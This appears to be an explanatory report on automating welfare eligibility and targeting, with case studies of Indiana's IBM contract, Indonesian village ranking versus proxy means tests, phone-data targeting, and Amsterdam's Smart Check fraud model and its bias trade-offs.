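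An editor with that authority could correct an error or put a zoning dispute on the front page, but does not have to live in the town. One part-time attorney in San Jose runs the papers for San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland. Daily News also uses AI to score each published article for newsworthiness, sources and political leaning, so the company applies its own idea of good local news to every town. Articles carry the name of a desk, such as "business" or "profiles," instead of a writer's. Some papers give all or part of the editor's name at the bottom of the site, as in "Edited by Jimmy," and others give none.

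## Indiana's replacement of welfare caseworkers, 2006 to 2009

In October 2007, Indiana began moving applications for food aid and health insurance out of county welfare offices and into a system of online forms, faxed documents and call centers. A mistake in one of these applications can leave a family without food aid or health insurance. The state canceled the contract for the system two years later. Because the system had reached only some counties by then, economists had another natural experiment to study. Ten years of litigation also left a detailed record of who was held accountable for the failures.

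### From a caseworker to a queue of tasks

Indiana's Family and Social Services Administration ran three programs for people on low incomes, largely with federal money. Food stamps, officially called SNAP, pay for groceries, Medicaid pays for medical care, and TANF, a much smaller program, gives cash to poor families with children. Applicants had to list everyone in the household with all their income and expenses, prove it with documents, and prove it again every six to twelve months to keep their benefits.

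Under the old system, each local caseworker had a set of families, met them in person and guided them through the process, as Wu and Meyer (2023) explain in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*. Under the new one, software queued each task for the next free employee, so callers spoke to someone different every time and no single worker saw a family's whole situation. Fred Gilbert, a retired caseworker from Fort Wayne, called this "piecework" in Virginia Eubanks's article *Want to Cut Welfare?* in The Nation.

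IBM led the project under a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract signed with the state in December 2006. Its main partner was Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), and about 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees moved to the companies' payrolls. The state kept control of policy and made the final decision on each case. But state employees based those decisions on information that ACS workers compiled, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Lawmakers*, so the official who could refuse an applicant had usually not dealt with that person.

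Indiana used rule-based software to book interviews, sort tasks and match refusals to standard codes. The software did not learn from past cases or predict anything about applicants, so it is not evidence of how accurately a modern AI model would judge eligibility. The case is still relevant because it shows what happened when a central system replaced caseworkers who knew the applicants' cases, and applicants can lose those caseworkers whatever kind of software is involved.

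### Why the state distrusted its caseworkers

Governor Mitch Daniels called the old arrangement "America's worst welfare system." He complained of errors, fraud, waste and poor service, and Indiana had the country's worst record for moving recipients into work, as the Indiana Court of Appeals recounts in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2014). Analysts had found that the people who most needed help were making more than two million unnecessary trips a year to welfare offices. The Indiana Governor's Office (2006) expected the project to save about $500 million in administrative costs.

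Some officials also believed that personal relationships between caseworkers and recipients invited fraud. In one case, a caseworker and members of an Indianapolis church congregation took $62,000 in food stamps and cash assistance. In NPR's *Automating Inequality*, Eubanks says the governor kept citing another case, in which two caseworkers colluded with recipients to take about $8,000. These cases show that such fraud happened, but not how common it was. Wu and Meyer note that Indiana's food stamp error rates in 2007 were slightly above the national average and below those of neighboring Ohio and Michigan.

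White caseworkers in the United States had also abused their discretion, using subjective rules about what counted as a "suitable home" to keep Black families off public assistance until the welfare-rights movement of the 1960s. A system that treated every applicant alike could in principle have been fairer, and one that people could use from home could have spared them a trip. Daniels was still making that case in December 2008, when he said that under the old system "you had to beg for an appointment face to face."

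### Muncie and the missing documents

Twelve counties in north-central Indiana switched first, in October 2007. In Muncie, the largest city among them, applicants faxed their documents to a processing center 40 miles away in Marion. So many pages disappeared there that advocates called it "the black hole in Marion." An application could require 20 to 30 documents, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that sued the state, and one missing document was enough for a refusal. Wu and Meyer, drawing on Eubanks's research, report that about 11,000 documents were waiting for processing in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 had gone missing by early 2009.

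Call centers could not keep up. Mitch Roob, who headed the state agency, complained to an IBM vice president of "tens of thousands of calls unanswered." Some call center workers fell so far behind that they recommended denying applications early to make their work look timely. Applicants then had to reapply or appeal, and either could take months.

Kay Walker, a township trustee, organized a public meeting in Muncie in May 2008, where dozens of welfare recipients spoke before a crowd of about 500. Christina King, a working mother of three with diabetes, described going without insulin for seven months after she lost Medicaid. Nobody at the meeting could restore a benefit or stop the rollout. The state had extended the system to 27 more counties in March, and it approved another 20 in May.

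The expansion had reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, which had 48 percent of the state's recipients. The state and IBM suspended it that September so that staff could help with flood relief, and the remaining 33 counties never switched.

### Comparing the 59 counties with the rest

Eubanks reports a million refusals in the first three years, 54 percent more than in the three years before. That figure does not show how many refusals were wrong, and a severe recession was increasing applications. Wu and Meyer's comparison of counties is stronger evidence. They linked the state's records on nearly three million recipients to federal tax data and compared changes in enrollment between the counties that switched and the others. The recession affected both groups, so a gap that opened only after the switch was probably caused by it. They left out Marion and Lake counties, the two most populous,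 because none of the automated counties resembled them.

Before October 2007, food stamp enrollment in the two groups had moved almost in parallel for 18 years. Afterwards it diverged sharply.

| Program | How often recipients renew | Enrollment one year after the switch | Change in the share leaving each month | Enrollment four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash aid) | Every 6 months | 24% lower | Up 1.05 percentage points | No difference |
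| Food stamps | Every 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | Up 0.74 points | 3% lower, but possibly by chance |
| Medicaid | Every 12 months | 4% lower | No clear change | 2% lower |

The table gives differences from counties that did not switch. New enrollments fell by similar amounts in all three programs, so the programs differed mainly in how many existing recipients lost benefits. Programs with more frequent renewals lost more people. Each renewal was another chance for a fax to get lost or a call to go unanswered.

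TANF recipients are also poorer on average than people on Medicaid, which might have made them less able to cope with the new system. To test this, Wu and Meyer looked only at people who had been receiving all three benefits before the switch. Over three years, their TANF enrollment fell 11.5 percent and their food stamp enrollment 4.2 percent, while their Medicaid enrollment barely changed. Because the same people were in all three programs, the difference had to come mainly from the programs' procedures.

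Economists disagree about whom such obstacles keep out. One theory holds that a tiresome process deters people who don't need the money much, which would help direct benefits to the poorest. Another holds that poverty, illness and stress make the process harder to complete, so the neediest give up or fail. Wu and Meyer found both effects, at different stages. People who joined food stamps in the automated counties had incomes 8.9 percent lower than new recipients elsewhere, after allowing for earlier differences, which suggests that somewhat better-off applicants had dropped out. People who left had incomes 7.9 percent lower than those who left elsewhere, and disability was 5.1 percent more common among them. They were also 3.5 percent more likely to be non-white.

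People still receiving food stamps were, on average, slightly poorer than before. That average excluded the poor and disabled people who had lost their benefits at renewal, so an official who looked only at it could conclude that the new system directed aid better. Overpayments in Indiana's food stamp program fell sharply after 2008 compared with the rest of the country, so some of the others who dropped out were probably ineligible. Refusing an eligible person is an error, but how many such errors a state should accept to prevent one improper payment is a value judgment. Christopher Holly, a Medicaid attorney in Bloomington, thought the system favored refusal and said it seemed "set up to play gotcha."

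The food stamp result is the most secure of the three. It changed little when Wu and Meyer left out the 26 counties worst hit by floods or added border counties in neighboring states to the comparison. They also compared Indiana as a whole with a weighted mix of other states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky, and found a gap that peaked at about 10 percent, which is plausible when only part of the state had switched. The Medicaid result is weaker. It loses statistical significance when the calculation allows for shocks shared by counties in the same region, so the evidence for a lasting 2 percent loss is suggestive at best.

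Indiana also took away dedicated caseworkers, moved staff to private companies, became less tolerant of mistakes on forms and opened call centers that left calls unanswered, all at the same time. Wu and Meyer's estimates measure the combined effect of these changes. A remote system with enough trained staff might have lost far fewer people, though the poorest counties, where residents probably most needed help with forms, had the largest losses.

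### "Failure to cooperate"

The agency refused many people for "failure to cooperate." In the fall of 2008 Omega Young received a letter telling her to renew her Medicaid. She was in the hospital with ovarian cancer and phoned to say she could not make the appointment, but the agency cut off her benefits for failure to cooperate. She lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments, and could no longer afford her medication or her rent. She died on March 1, 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

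Such an appeal leads to a fair hearing, where someone who has lost or been refused a benefit can challenge the decision. The US Supreme Court held in 1970 that states must give people on welfare notice of the reasons and a chance to argue back before ending their benefits. The hearings gave Indiana's residents a forum that could reverse decisions, but they corrected mistakes slowly. Jamie Andree of Indiana Legal Services, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, said a case might take a year to resolve and that most people stopped getting medical care while they waited. Virginia Eubanks points out that IBM had little reason to want fewer hearings, because the state had to hold and pay for them.

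Applicants also had trouble preparing for a hearing because they did not know what they had done wrong. The agency's refusal notice gave a standard phrase, such as "Failure to cooperate in verifying income," without specifying which document was missing. Someone who had faxed 25 pages would have to show that every one had arrived on time. The notice listed a toll-free number and a mailing address, whereas the agency's form for requesting documents gave the interviewer's name and contact details.

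The ACLU of Indiana brought a class action over the notices in 2008. According to the Indianapolis Business Journal, the agency replied that it contacted applicants several times, by phone and in writing, and that the code identified the broad category of the problem. The Indiana Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), holding that due process requires a state to give the individual facts behind a refusal. It adopted a federal court's reasoning that people tend to assume a government agency's calculations are correct, so many mistakes will go uncorrected without an explanation.

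The ruling gave applicants a right to reasons for a denial, but not to a caseworker. The agency knew that Sheila Perdue, for whom the case is named, had a hearing impairment. Its system automatically booked her for a telephone interview, and the agency then refused her benefits for failing to cooperate, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Social-services recipients entitled to injunctive relief*. A lower court had ordered the agency to provide her with a caseworker or similar help. The Supreme Court agreed that the agency must accommodate her disability but let it choose how. It also allowed the agency to keep refusing food stamps to people who failed to cooperate, provided it explained what they had failed to do.

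By then the state had changed the system, although an ACLU lawyer said that the problem with the notices persisted.

### Who made the state change course

Residents could not dismiss IBM, and the contract gave them no part in judging its work. Their complaints took effect through lawmakers and federal officials with power over the state. Several lawmakers from Evansville led criticism in the legislature, and a bill in the state senate would have put a state caseworker in every township office. In June 2008, federal food stamp officials asked for a plan to deal with late decisions. In July 2009, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid told Indiana that it was breaking federal rules, citing long waits and people wrongly removed from the program.

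In March 2009 Roob's successor, Anne Murphy, sent IBM a list of 36 problems, and the two sides agreed on a plan to correct them. On October 15 she announced that the state was canceling the contract. One of the state's complaints was that the rate of mishandled claims had risen from 4.38 percent to 18.2 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Indiana Threatens to End $1.2 Billion Welfare Contract*. Days later, a federal judge ordered the state to deal with its late food stamp decisions, in a suit covering every applicant of the past 19 months.

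Daniels called the project a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice." The state replaced it with a hybrid that kept online applications but returned eligibility decisions to local offices, where applicants could again meet the staff handling their cases. An elected governor could reverse the policy, and did so two years after the first counties switched, so voters regained much of the local accountability they had lost.

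Indiana had difficulty ending its reliance on the companies. Scott Severns, a lawyer who represented about 150 people on Medicaid and food stamps, had warned before the cancellation that "those guys run the system now," because the state's caseworkers had left or gone to work for ACS. After dismissing IBM, the state gave a new eight-year contract worth $638 million to ACS, which welfare advocates blamed for many of the problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Indiana’s bumpy road to privatization* (2011).

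### Ten years in court

Indiana and IBM sued each other on the same day in May 2010. The state wanted more than $170 million for poor performance, and IBM wanted about $52 million in fees and equipment costs.

The trial showed that the contract's measures had little to do with whether families received their benefits on time. IBM consistently met 19 of its 24 main performance targets, including those for scanning documents and keeping the computers running. It repeatedly missed the targets for processing applications on time, but the penalty for missing any target was the same small amount, between $500 and $5,000. The state estimated that at least 80,000 of about a million applications were late in a single year. Other standards, including those for accuracy, were to apply only after every county had switched, so they never took effect.

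IBM blamed the state's own plan to eliminate face-to-face meetings. Judge David Dreyer found in 2012 that IBM had not seriously breached the contract and awarded it $52 million plus interest, but wrote that "neither party deserves to win this case." The higher courts disagreed with him about the breach. The appeals judges reasoned that IBM would presumably not have signed if it thought the concept unworkable. The Indiana Supreme Court held in *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) that the company's repeated failures, taken together, were serious enough for the state to end the contract. It rejected the recession and the floods as excuses because IBM had not used the contract's procedures for such events.

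Another trial judge then set the state's damages at $128 million. After a deduction for what the state owed IBM, the company had to pay $78.2 million, and the justices upheld that sum in *International Business Machines Corporation v. State of Indiana* (2019). They revised the opinion slightly that October, about ten years after the cancellation.

Nearly all of the $128 million compensated the state for the extra cost of the hybrid system. Justice Geoffrey Slaughter dissented, arguing that IBM had never agreed to provide local offices and that the state had chosen to pay more for them. The dispute was over what IBM owed the state, and the families who had lost food stamps or Medicaid were not parties to it. They had to seek redress through their own hearings and lawsuits.

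### Social Security's AI phone agent

The Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, has since moved some of its contact with the public to software. In February 2025 it announced plans to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000, and during that year it introduced an AI agent on its national telephone line. The agent converses with callers, which Indiana's software could not do, but it does not decide claims, whereas Indiana's system handled the evidence on which eligibility depended.

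The type of benefit matters too. Eubanks, a sharp critic of the Indiana project, considers Social Security a successful case of automation because the agency calculates retirement benefits from a person's work credits and does not have to keep checking income. A retired worker who gets a poor answer on the phone will normally still receive next month's payment. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which the same agency pays to elderly and disabled people with little money, is closer to the Indiana programs. It has limits on income and assets, so a recipient who cannot reach anyone about a change in earnings or a request for documents may lose money.

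Wu and Meyer also found that SSI enrollment fell by 2 to 3 percent in the counties that switched, even though IBM had no part in running SSI. They suggest that applicants may have missed information about other programs that a caseworker would have given them in person. A phone agent could fail in the same way if it answers only the question a caller thinks to ask.

It will be harder to find out whether that is happening with the AI agent. Indiana left 33 counties with their old offices, but the agent serves a single national line, so there are no comparable places without it. Faster answers would improve on Indiana's call centers but would not show whether callers kept the benefits they were entitled to.

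## Choosing who is poor: a formula against village meetings in Indonesia

Indiana could ask applicants for documents to prove their income. Many poor Indonesians work informally and have no such documents, so a government that wants to give them cash has to identify them some other way. One option is a proxy means test, a statistical formula that predicts a household's spending from things an official can check, such as its roof and cooking fuel. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Another option is to let villagers choose who receives the cash.

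For Indonesia's Direct Cash Assistance program, launched in 2005, officials asked neighborhood leaders to suggest households and then applied a formula to those households. The World Bank estimated that 45 percent of the money went to households that were not poor, while 47 percent of poor households got nothing. When the program returned in 2008, people protested about the lists. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part, and some village leaders resigned because they did not want to defend the lists to residents.

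### Three ways to draw up a list

*Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared the methods in an experiment run with the government in 640 villages. The researchers picked one neighborhood in each village, with 54 households on average, and gave about three in ten households a single payment of 30,000 rupiah (about $3, or a little more than a day's wage). The government fixed the number of recipients in advance, and the researchers randomly assigned each neighborhood to one of three ways of choosing them.

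In 209 neighborhoods, officials went door to door and recorded 49 facts about each household, including its walls, its possessions and the schooling of its head. A computer used a formula to predict each household's spending from these facts, and the households with the lowest predictions got the money. Statisticians had used earlier surveys to set the formula's weights separately for each district. On average, the formulas explained about half of the variation in spending between households.

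In 214 neighborhoods, residents met to rank all the households, and 45 percent of households attended on average. A facilitator asked what distinguished poor households from better-off ones, then hung a string across the room, with one end for the richest and the other for the poorest. He put up cards with the households' names one at a time, asking each time who was better off. He read the ranking aloud before recording it, so that people could still change it.

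The other 217 neighborhoods held the same kind of meeting, but residents knew that officials would check the result. The officials visited the lowest-ranked households, 1.5 times as many as the program could pay, and the formula determined which of them would receive the money.

### How the formula scores a family

Alatas and colleagues published the formula's weights for each district. A hypothetical family of four in Demak, in Central Java, has a predicted spending of 260,000 rupiah (about $26) per person a month, based on its size, schooling and other answers. The formula works with the logarithm of spending, so each further answer raises or lowers the prediction by a percentage. In Demak, cooking with something other than firewood adds 0.155 to the logarithm, which raises the prediction by 17 percent, to about 304,000 rupiah. A private toilet adds 0.094, which raises it another 10 percent,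 to about 334,000. If the neighborhood's quota runs out at 320,000, the family gets no payment because it has a private toilet.

If the toilet belongs to the house next door, the refusal is an error that a second visit could correct. But if the family's harvest has just failed, the official may have recorded everything correctly, and the formula will still not account for the family's trouble because it doesn't include harvests.

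### Error rates and complaints

Before the experiment, surveyors asked 5,756 households about their spending. Alatas and colleagues counted an error when a household that spent less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, got nothing, or when a household that spent more got the money. In the table, the figure for each kind of meeting is the formula's average plus the estimated difference between that kind of meeting and the formula.

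| Outcome | Formula | Meeting | Meeting, then formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| All households treated wrongly | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Other households included | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Neighborhood heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Complaints in the suggestion box, per neighborhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Complaints to the neighborhood head | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
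| Cost per village, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

Every method missed about half of the poor. The formula's three-point advantage was only marginally significant and came mostly from households near the poverty line. Meetings did at least as well at finding the very poorest. In a simulation of a larger program paying $10 a month, the choice of method made no significant difference to the poverty rate. However, the design held the formula back by setting a fixed quota for each neighborhood, which prevented it from sending more money to poorer places. Without that limit, its advantage would have been about six points.

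Residents were more satisfied with the meetings than with the formula, even though most of them had no part in the decisions. In half of the neighborhoods that held meetings, the head invited no more than seven people, and satisfaction was just as high there. Either people liked the resulting list better, or it was enough for them to know that local people had made it. The third group of neighborhoods, where residents were consulted but a formula could overrule them, produced fewer complaints than those under the formula alone, but surveyed households were no more satisfied with the method. This approach cost the most and gained less goodwill than letting residents decide.

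Staff posted every list at food stalls, mosques and similar places, with a stack of complaint cards beside it, but by then the list was final. Neighbors could object in time to change the result only at the meetings.

Alatas and colleagues also used the small meetings to test whether local leaders steered money to their families, which economists call elite capture. Error rates were the same whether leaders met alone or everyone was welcome. Leaders might have dominated the open meetings too, so the researchers also checked who got the money. Leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be chosen at open meetings than by the formula. Most of that gap disappeared in the leaders-only meetings, but leaders and their relatives were still no more likely to be chosen there than by the formula.

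### What villagers meant by poor

If leaders did not distort the meetings' rankings, something else must explain why those rankings differed from household spending. Surveyors had privately asked eight residents in each neighborhood to rank one another from poorest to richest. Alatas and colleagues compared each method's list with these and other rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The formula's lists scored 0.45 against household spending, and the meetings' lists scored 0.39. Against the residents' private rankings, the formula's lists scored 0.51 and the meetings' lists 0.75. The meetings' lists also came closer to families' views of their own poverty.

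Villagers judged poverty by more than spending per person. Among households that spent the same per person, they ranked widows' households about 11 percentage points closer to the poor end. They treated large households as better off than their spending per person implied, presumably because such households share costs. They also ranked families related to local leaders as richer, perhaps because those families could ask for help in a bad year. More than one group held this view. Afternoon meetings drew more women than evening ones but produced much the same rankings.

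Alatas and colleagues think that a difference in values explains most of the gap, though they cannot rule out that villagers knew less than the officials in some respects. The villagers' rankings contained information about spending that the formula lacked, and at the start of a meeting villagers made no more errors than the formula did.

Part of what the table counts as error is therefore a value judgment. Even a formula that predicted spending perfectly would rank a widow and a married couple equally if they spent the same, and a village that thought the widow should come first would still object. Yet research on choosing aid recipients is largely about error rates, as *AllotNet* (2026) observes, and calculating an error rate means treating the definition of poverty as settled.

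Villagers also made ordinary mistakes at the meetings. The meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and error rates were five to ten percentage points lower for the first households ranked than for those ranked in the second half. Households were ranked in random order, so tiredness is the likely cause. Those ranked late were more likely to get the money, and the extra errors were mostly payments to better-off families. Values can't explain these mistakes, or why both methods missed half of the poor, which happened mostly because poverty is hard to identify.

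### When the stakes were higher

A payment of $3 may be too small to tempt anyone to cheat. *Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) examines a program worth almost $1,000 per household over six years. In 2010 and 2011, 100 villages chose who would join it. They started from a list that the formula had drawn up for about three quarters of the places, and they could add or remove names. The households they chose spent about 10 percent more than those the formula picked elsewhere, but residents were again more satisfied with the process. Unlike in the first experiment, residents did not want fewer changes to the final list.

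During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government let villages across the country choose recipients for emergency cash. Village heads appointed small committees to draft the lists, and a public meeting reviewed them. By November 2020 more than eight million households had received about $150 each. Sumarto and colleagues had no comparison villages, so they could only simulate what a formula would have done, using up-to-date survey data that a real program would rarely have. The villages' recipients were about 13 percent better off than the households the formula would have chosen. In both programs, villages gave extra weight to widows and people who had recently been ill.

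### How much neighbors know

One argument for village meetings is that neighbors notice when a family has fallen on hard times, whereas a formula takes account only of its house. Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo (2025), in *How much do our neighbors really know?*, tested this with 300 families in ten rice-farming communities in Central Java, where most people knew one another well. They asked participants whether three other families had suffered a recent setback, such as a poor harvest. According to Trachtman's *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, participants said they did not know in 43 percent of cases, and those who did answer were no more accurate than random guesses.

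Participants also ranked ten families to decide who would get a $1 payment. These rankings nearly matched their rankings of the same families by assets, with a score of 0.89. Since a formula can record assets too, this weakens the case that local knowledge reveals sudden hardship. It matters less for the claim about values, because villagers may know who is a widow without knowing whose harvest failed. Participants ranked families alone, though, and a meeting might pool what each person knows.

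### Favoritism in everyday programs

Indonesia's regular programs had more favoritism than the experiment. *Does Elite Capture Matter?* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 400 villages and compared households with the same spending. Formal leaders and their relatives were five percentage points more likely to get cash assistance, eight points more likely to get free health insurance and three points more likely to get subsidized rice. Informal leaders, such as teachers and religious figures, were less likely to get each benefit. The paper's 2013 version adds that the favoritism occurred when benefits were handed out, not when the lists were drawn up.

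The researchers estimated that ending this favoritism would raise the programs' total benefit by about half of one percent, since the formal leaders' families were few and only 9 percent richer than others. Applying the formula to every household with high-quality data would raise it by more than 20 times as much. Trachtman mentions evidence from Malawi that favoritism there did not make selection less accurate either. A family whose place went to the village head's cousin still has a legitimate complaint, even if both households are poor, and the person it would naturally complain to is the village head.

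### Selection from phone records

Using machine learning only to replace the statistics in the formula often brings a modest improvement, according to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025). A larger change is to replace the door-to-door survey as well, by using machine learning on data collected without household visits. Togo did this with mobile phone records for Novissi, an emergency cash program with enough money for 29 percent of those who registered in eligible areas.

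*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* evaluated the method by checking how well it found the poorest 29 percent in two surveys. The first recorded what people spent. The second, carried out by phone in 2020, did not, so the researchers used a proxy means test to determine who was poor. On the second survey, a model would therefore score well for reproducing that formula's mistakes and its definition of poverty.

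*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) made the first direct comparison of all three approaches, in southern Bangladesh. The phone model predicted spending from 1,578 measures of phone use, such as how people topped up their credit, how much mobile data they used and which cell towers they connected to. The formula used 45 facts from a household survey. For the third method, 12 to 25 residents in each of 180 neighborhoods met to rank their neighbors.

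The aim was to find the poorest 21 percent, measured by spending. The formula found 52 percent of them, the phone model 32 percent and the meetings 26 percent, while picking names at random would have found 21 percent. The formula used careful survey data, so it would probably do somewhat worse in a real program. Visiting every household is also expensive. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programs, mainly those with small budgets and many people to screen.

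Their meetings, like Indonesia's, favored widows and widowers, but the results give less support to the idea that meetings express a community's values. The meetings' rankings matched families' own sense of their wealth no better than the phone model's did, and the formula's matched it more closely. Neighbors who ranked one another privately also identified low spenders better than the meetings did, so some of what people knew may have been lost in the discussion. With only 12 to 25 people, the meetings may also have represented their neighborhoods less well than the Indonesian meetings, which nearly half of all households attended.

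The phone model was more likely to leave out people who made many calls and sent many texts. It also ranked households without phones last, although in this area they were no poorer on average than others. A family can show a visiting official that he has miscounted its rooms, but a family left out by the model would struggle to find out which of the 1,578 inputs was wrong, or whom to ask. To protect privacy, phone company staff calculated those inputs, and the researchers never saw the raw records.

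## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm and the benefit recipients who opposed it

Amsterdam consulted residents about a model before using it, whereas Indonesian villagers could argue about who was poor but were not asked what the formula should count. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine-learning program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. In late 2021 city staff presented the plan to a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, and the council advised the city to stop. The city continued for another 20 months before stopping for a narrower reason.

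### The caseworker's first look

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities. A suspicious application can go to investigators, who may ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. Payments can be late while they check. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to figures that Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, gave reporters. The figures appear in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

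Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city was not trying to catch as many fraudsters as possible. Applicants who are overpaid have to return the money, so an early check can keep them out of debt. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

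Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The national government had resigned in 2021 over a scandal in which it wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefits fraud, after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. Amsterdam itself had once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighborhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

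### Fifteen inputs and several checks

Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff could see what had raised a particular score.

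The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. City employees had judged which of those cases deserved investigation, a judgment the city admitted was subjective. The cases were also unrepresentative, since more than half counted as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

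A high score alone could not disqualify an applicant. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application warranted investigation, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department made the final decision. In *AVG Onderzoek*, a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) doubts that such checks are always meaningful, because people tend to accept a computer's label even when there are signs that it is wrong.

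The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but its legal basis was thin. The city relied on a general duty to investigate whether benefits are lawful, and conceded that the law described this duty only in outline.

### Four measures of unfairness

The city tested whether Smart Check wrongly flagged some groups more than others, sending them to investigators when there was nothing to find. This bias can be measured in several ways, which can give conflicting results. Lighthouse Reports calculated four of these measures for the first version of the model.

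| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants: share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| All applicants: share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to find: share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flagged applicants: share with nothing to find | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, which reflects that its flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

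Better programming could not have removed the conflict. Judging by the figures, about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch. Suppose the model had flagged 400 of every 1,000 people in each group, and 150 of those flags had been mistaken. The groups would then be equal on three of the measures. But about 400 of the 1,000 non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation, compared with 530 of the Dutch, so the chance of being wrongly flagged would have been 37 percent for these non-Dutch applicants and 28 percent for their Dutch counterparts. The 60 and 47 percent figures depend on staff judgments, which may have been biased.

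The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because groundless investigations do real harm and it wanted every group to bear that burden equally. This was a defensible value judgment, though other choices were also defensible.

### The first version, the correction and the pilot

The team ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 percent more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals.

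To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that did not. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the data, and the gap in wrongful flags almost disappeared. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

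The team corrected only for nationality, and other gaps remained or grew. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. The first version had already treated full-time parents worse than other applicants, and the corrected version widened that gap. Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city, warned that a model could look fair to migrants as a whole and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighborhoods.

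In 2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The caseworkers' bias had run in the same direction. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of finding a problem in each one barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for a flag was too low for a population with far fewer problem cases than the training data. Raising it would have reduced flags but would not necessarily have removed the reversed bias, which is harder to explain.

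The city's account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a website for the city's research, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, Lighthouse reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there were no human decisions on the same applications to compare. Lighthouse also had to rely on totals that the city calculated, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

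### Why the Participation Council said no

The Participation Council, which had up to 15 members, advised the city on work and welfare. City staff showed them what the model was for, what data it used, how the team had tested it for bias, and how it would change the way applications were handled. The members asked questions, met with the team twice more and deliberated among themselves. Anke van der Vliet, who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said they wanted to know "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

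In March 2022, two months before the team got its first test results, the council formally advised the city to end the project. One of its objections was that using variables such as year of birth was discriminatory. The team accepted this, removed age and cut the number of variables.

The council's other objections did not depend on how well the model worked. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. In 1,000 applications, even a model that made no mistakes would process the personal data of about 970 people who had not committed fraud in order to find 30 who had. The council also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control.

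The city could reply that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and according to its documents, 95 percent of applications were unclear or incomplete. Bagchi asks why the city did not fix that problem first, since clearer applications might have made a model unnecessary. Advocates wanted the city to address benefits that lagged behind the cost of living and the requirement that recipients document every change in their lives. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

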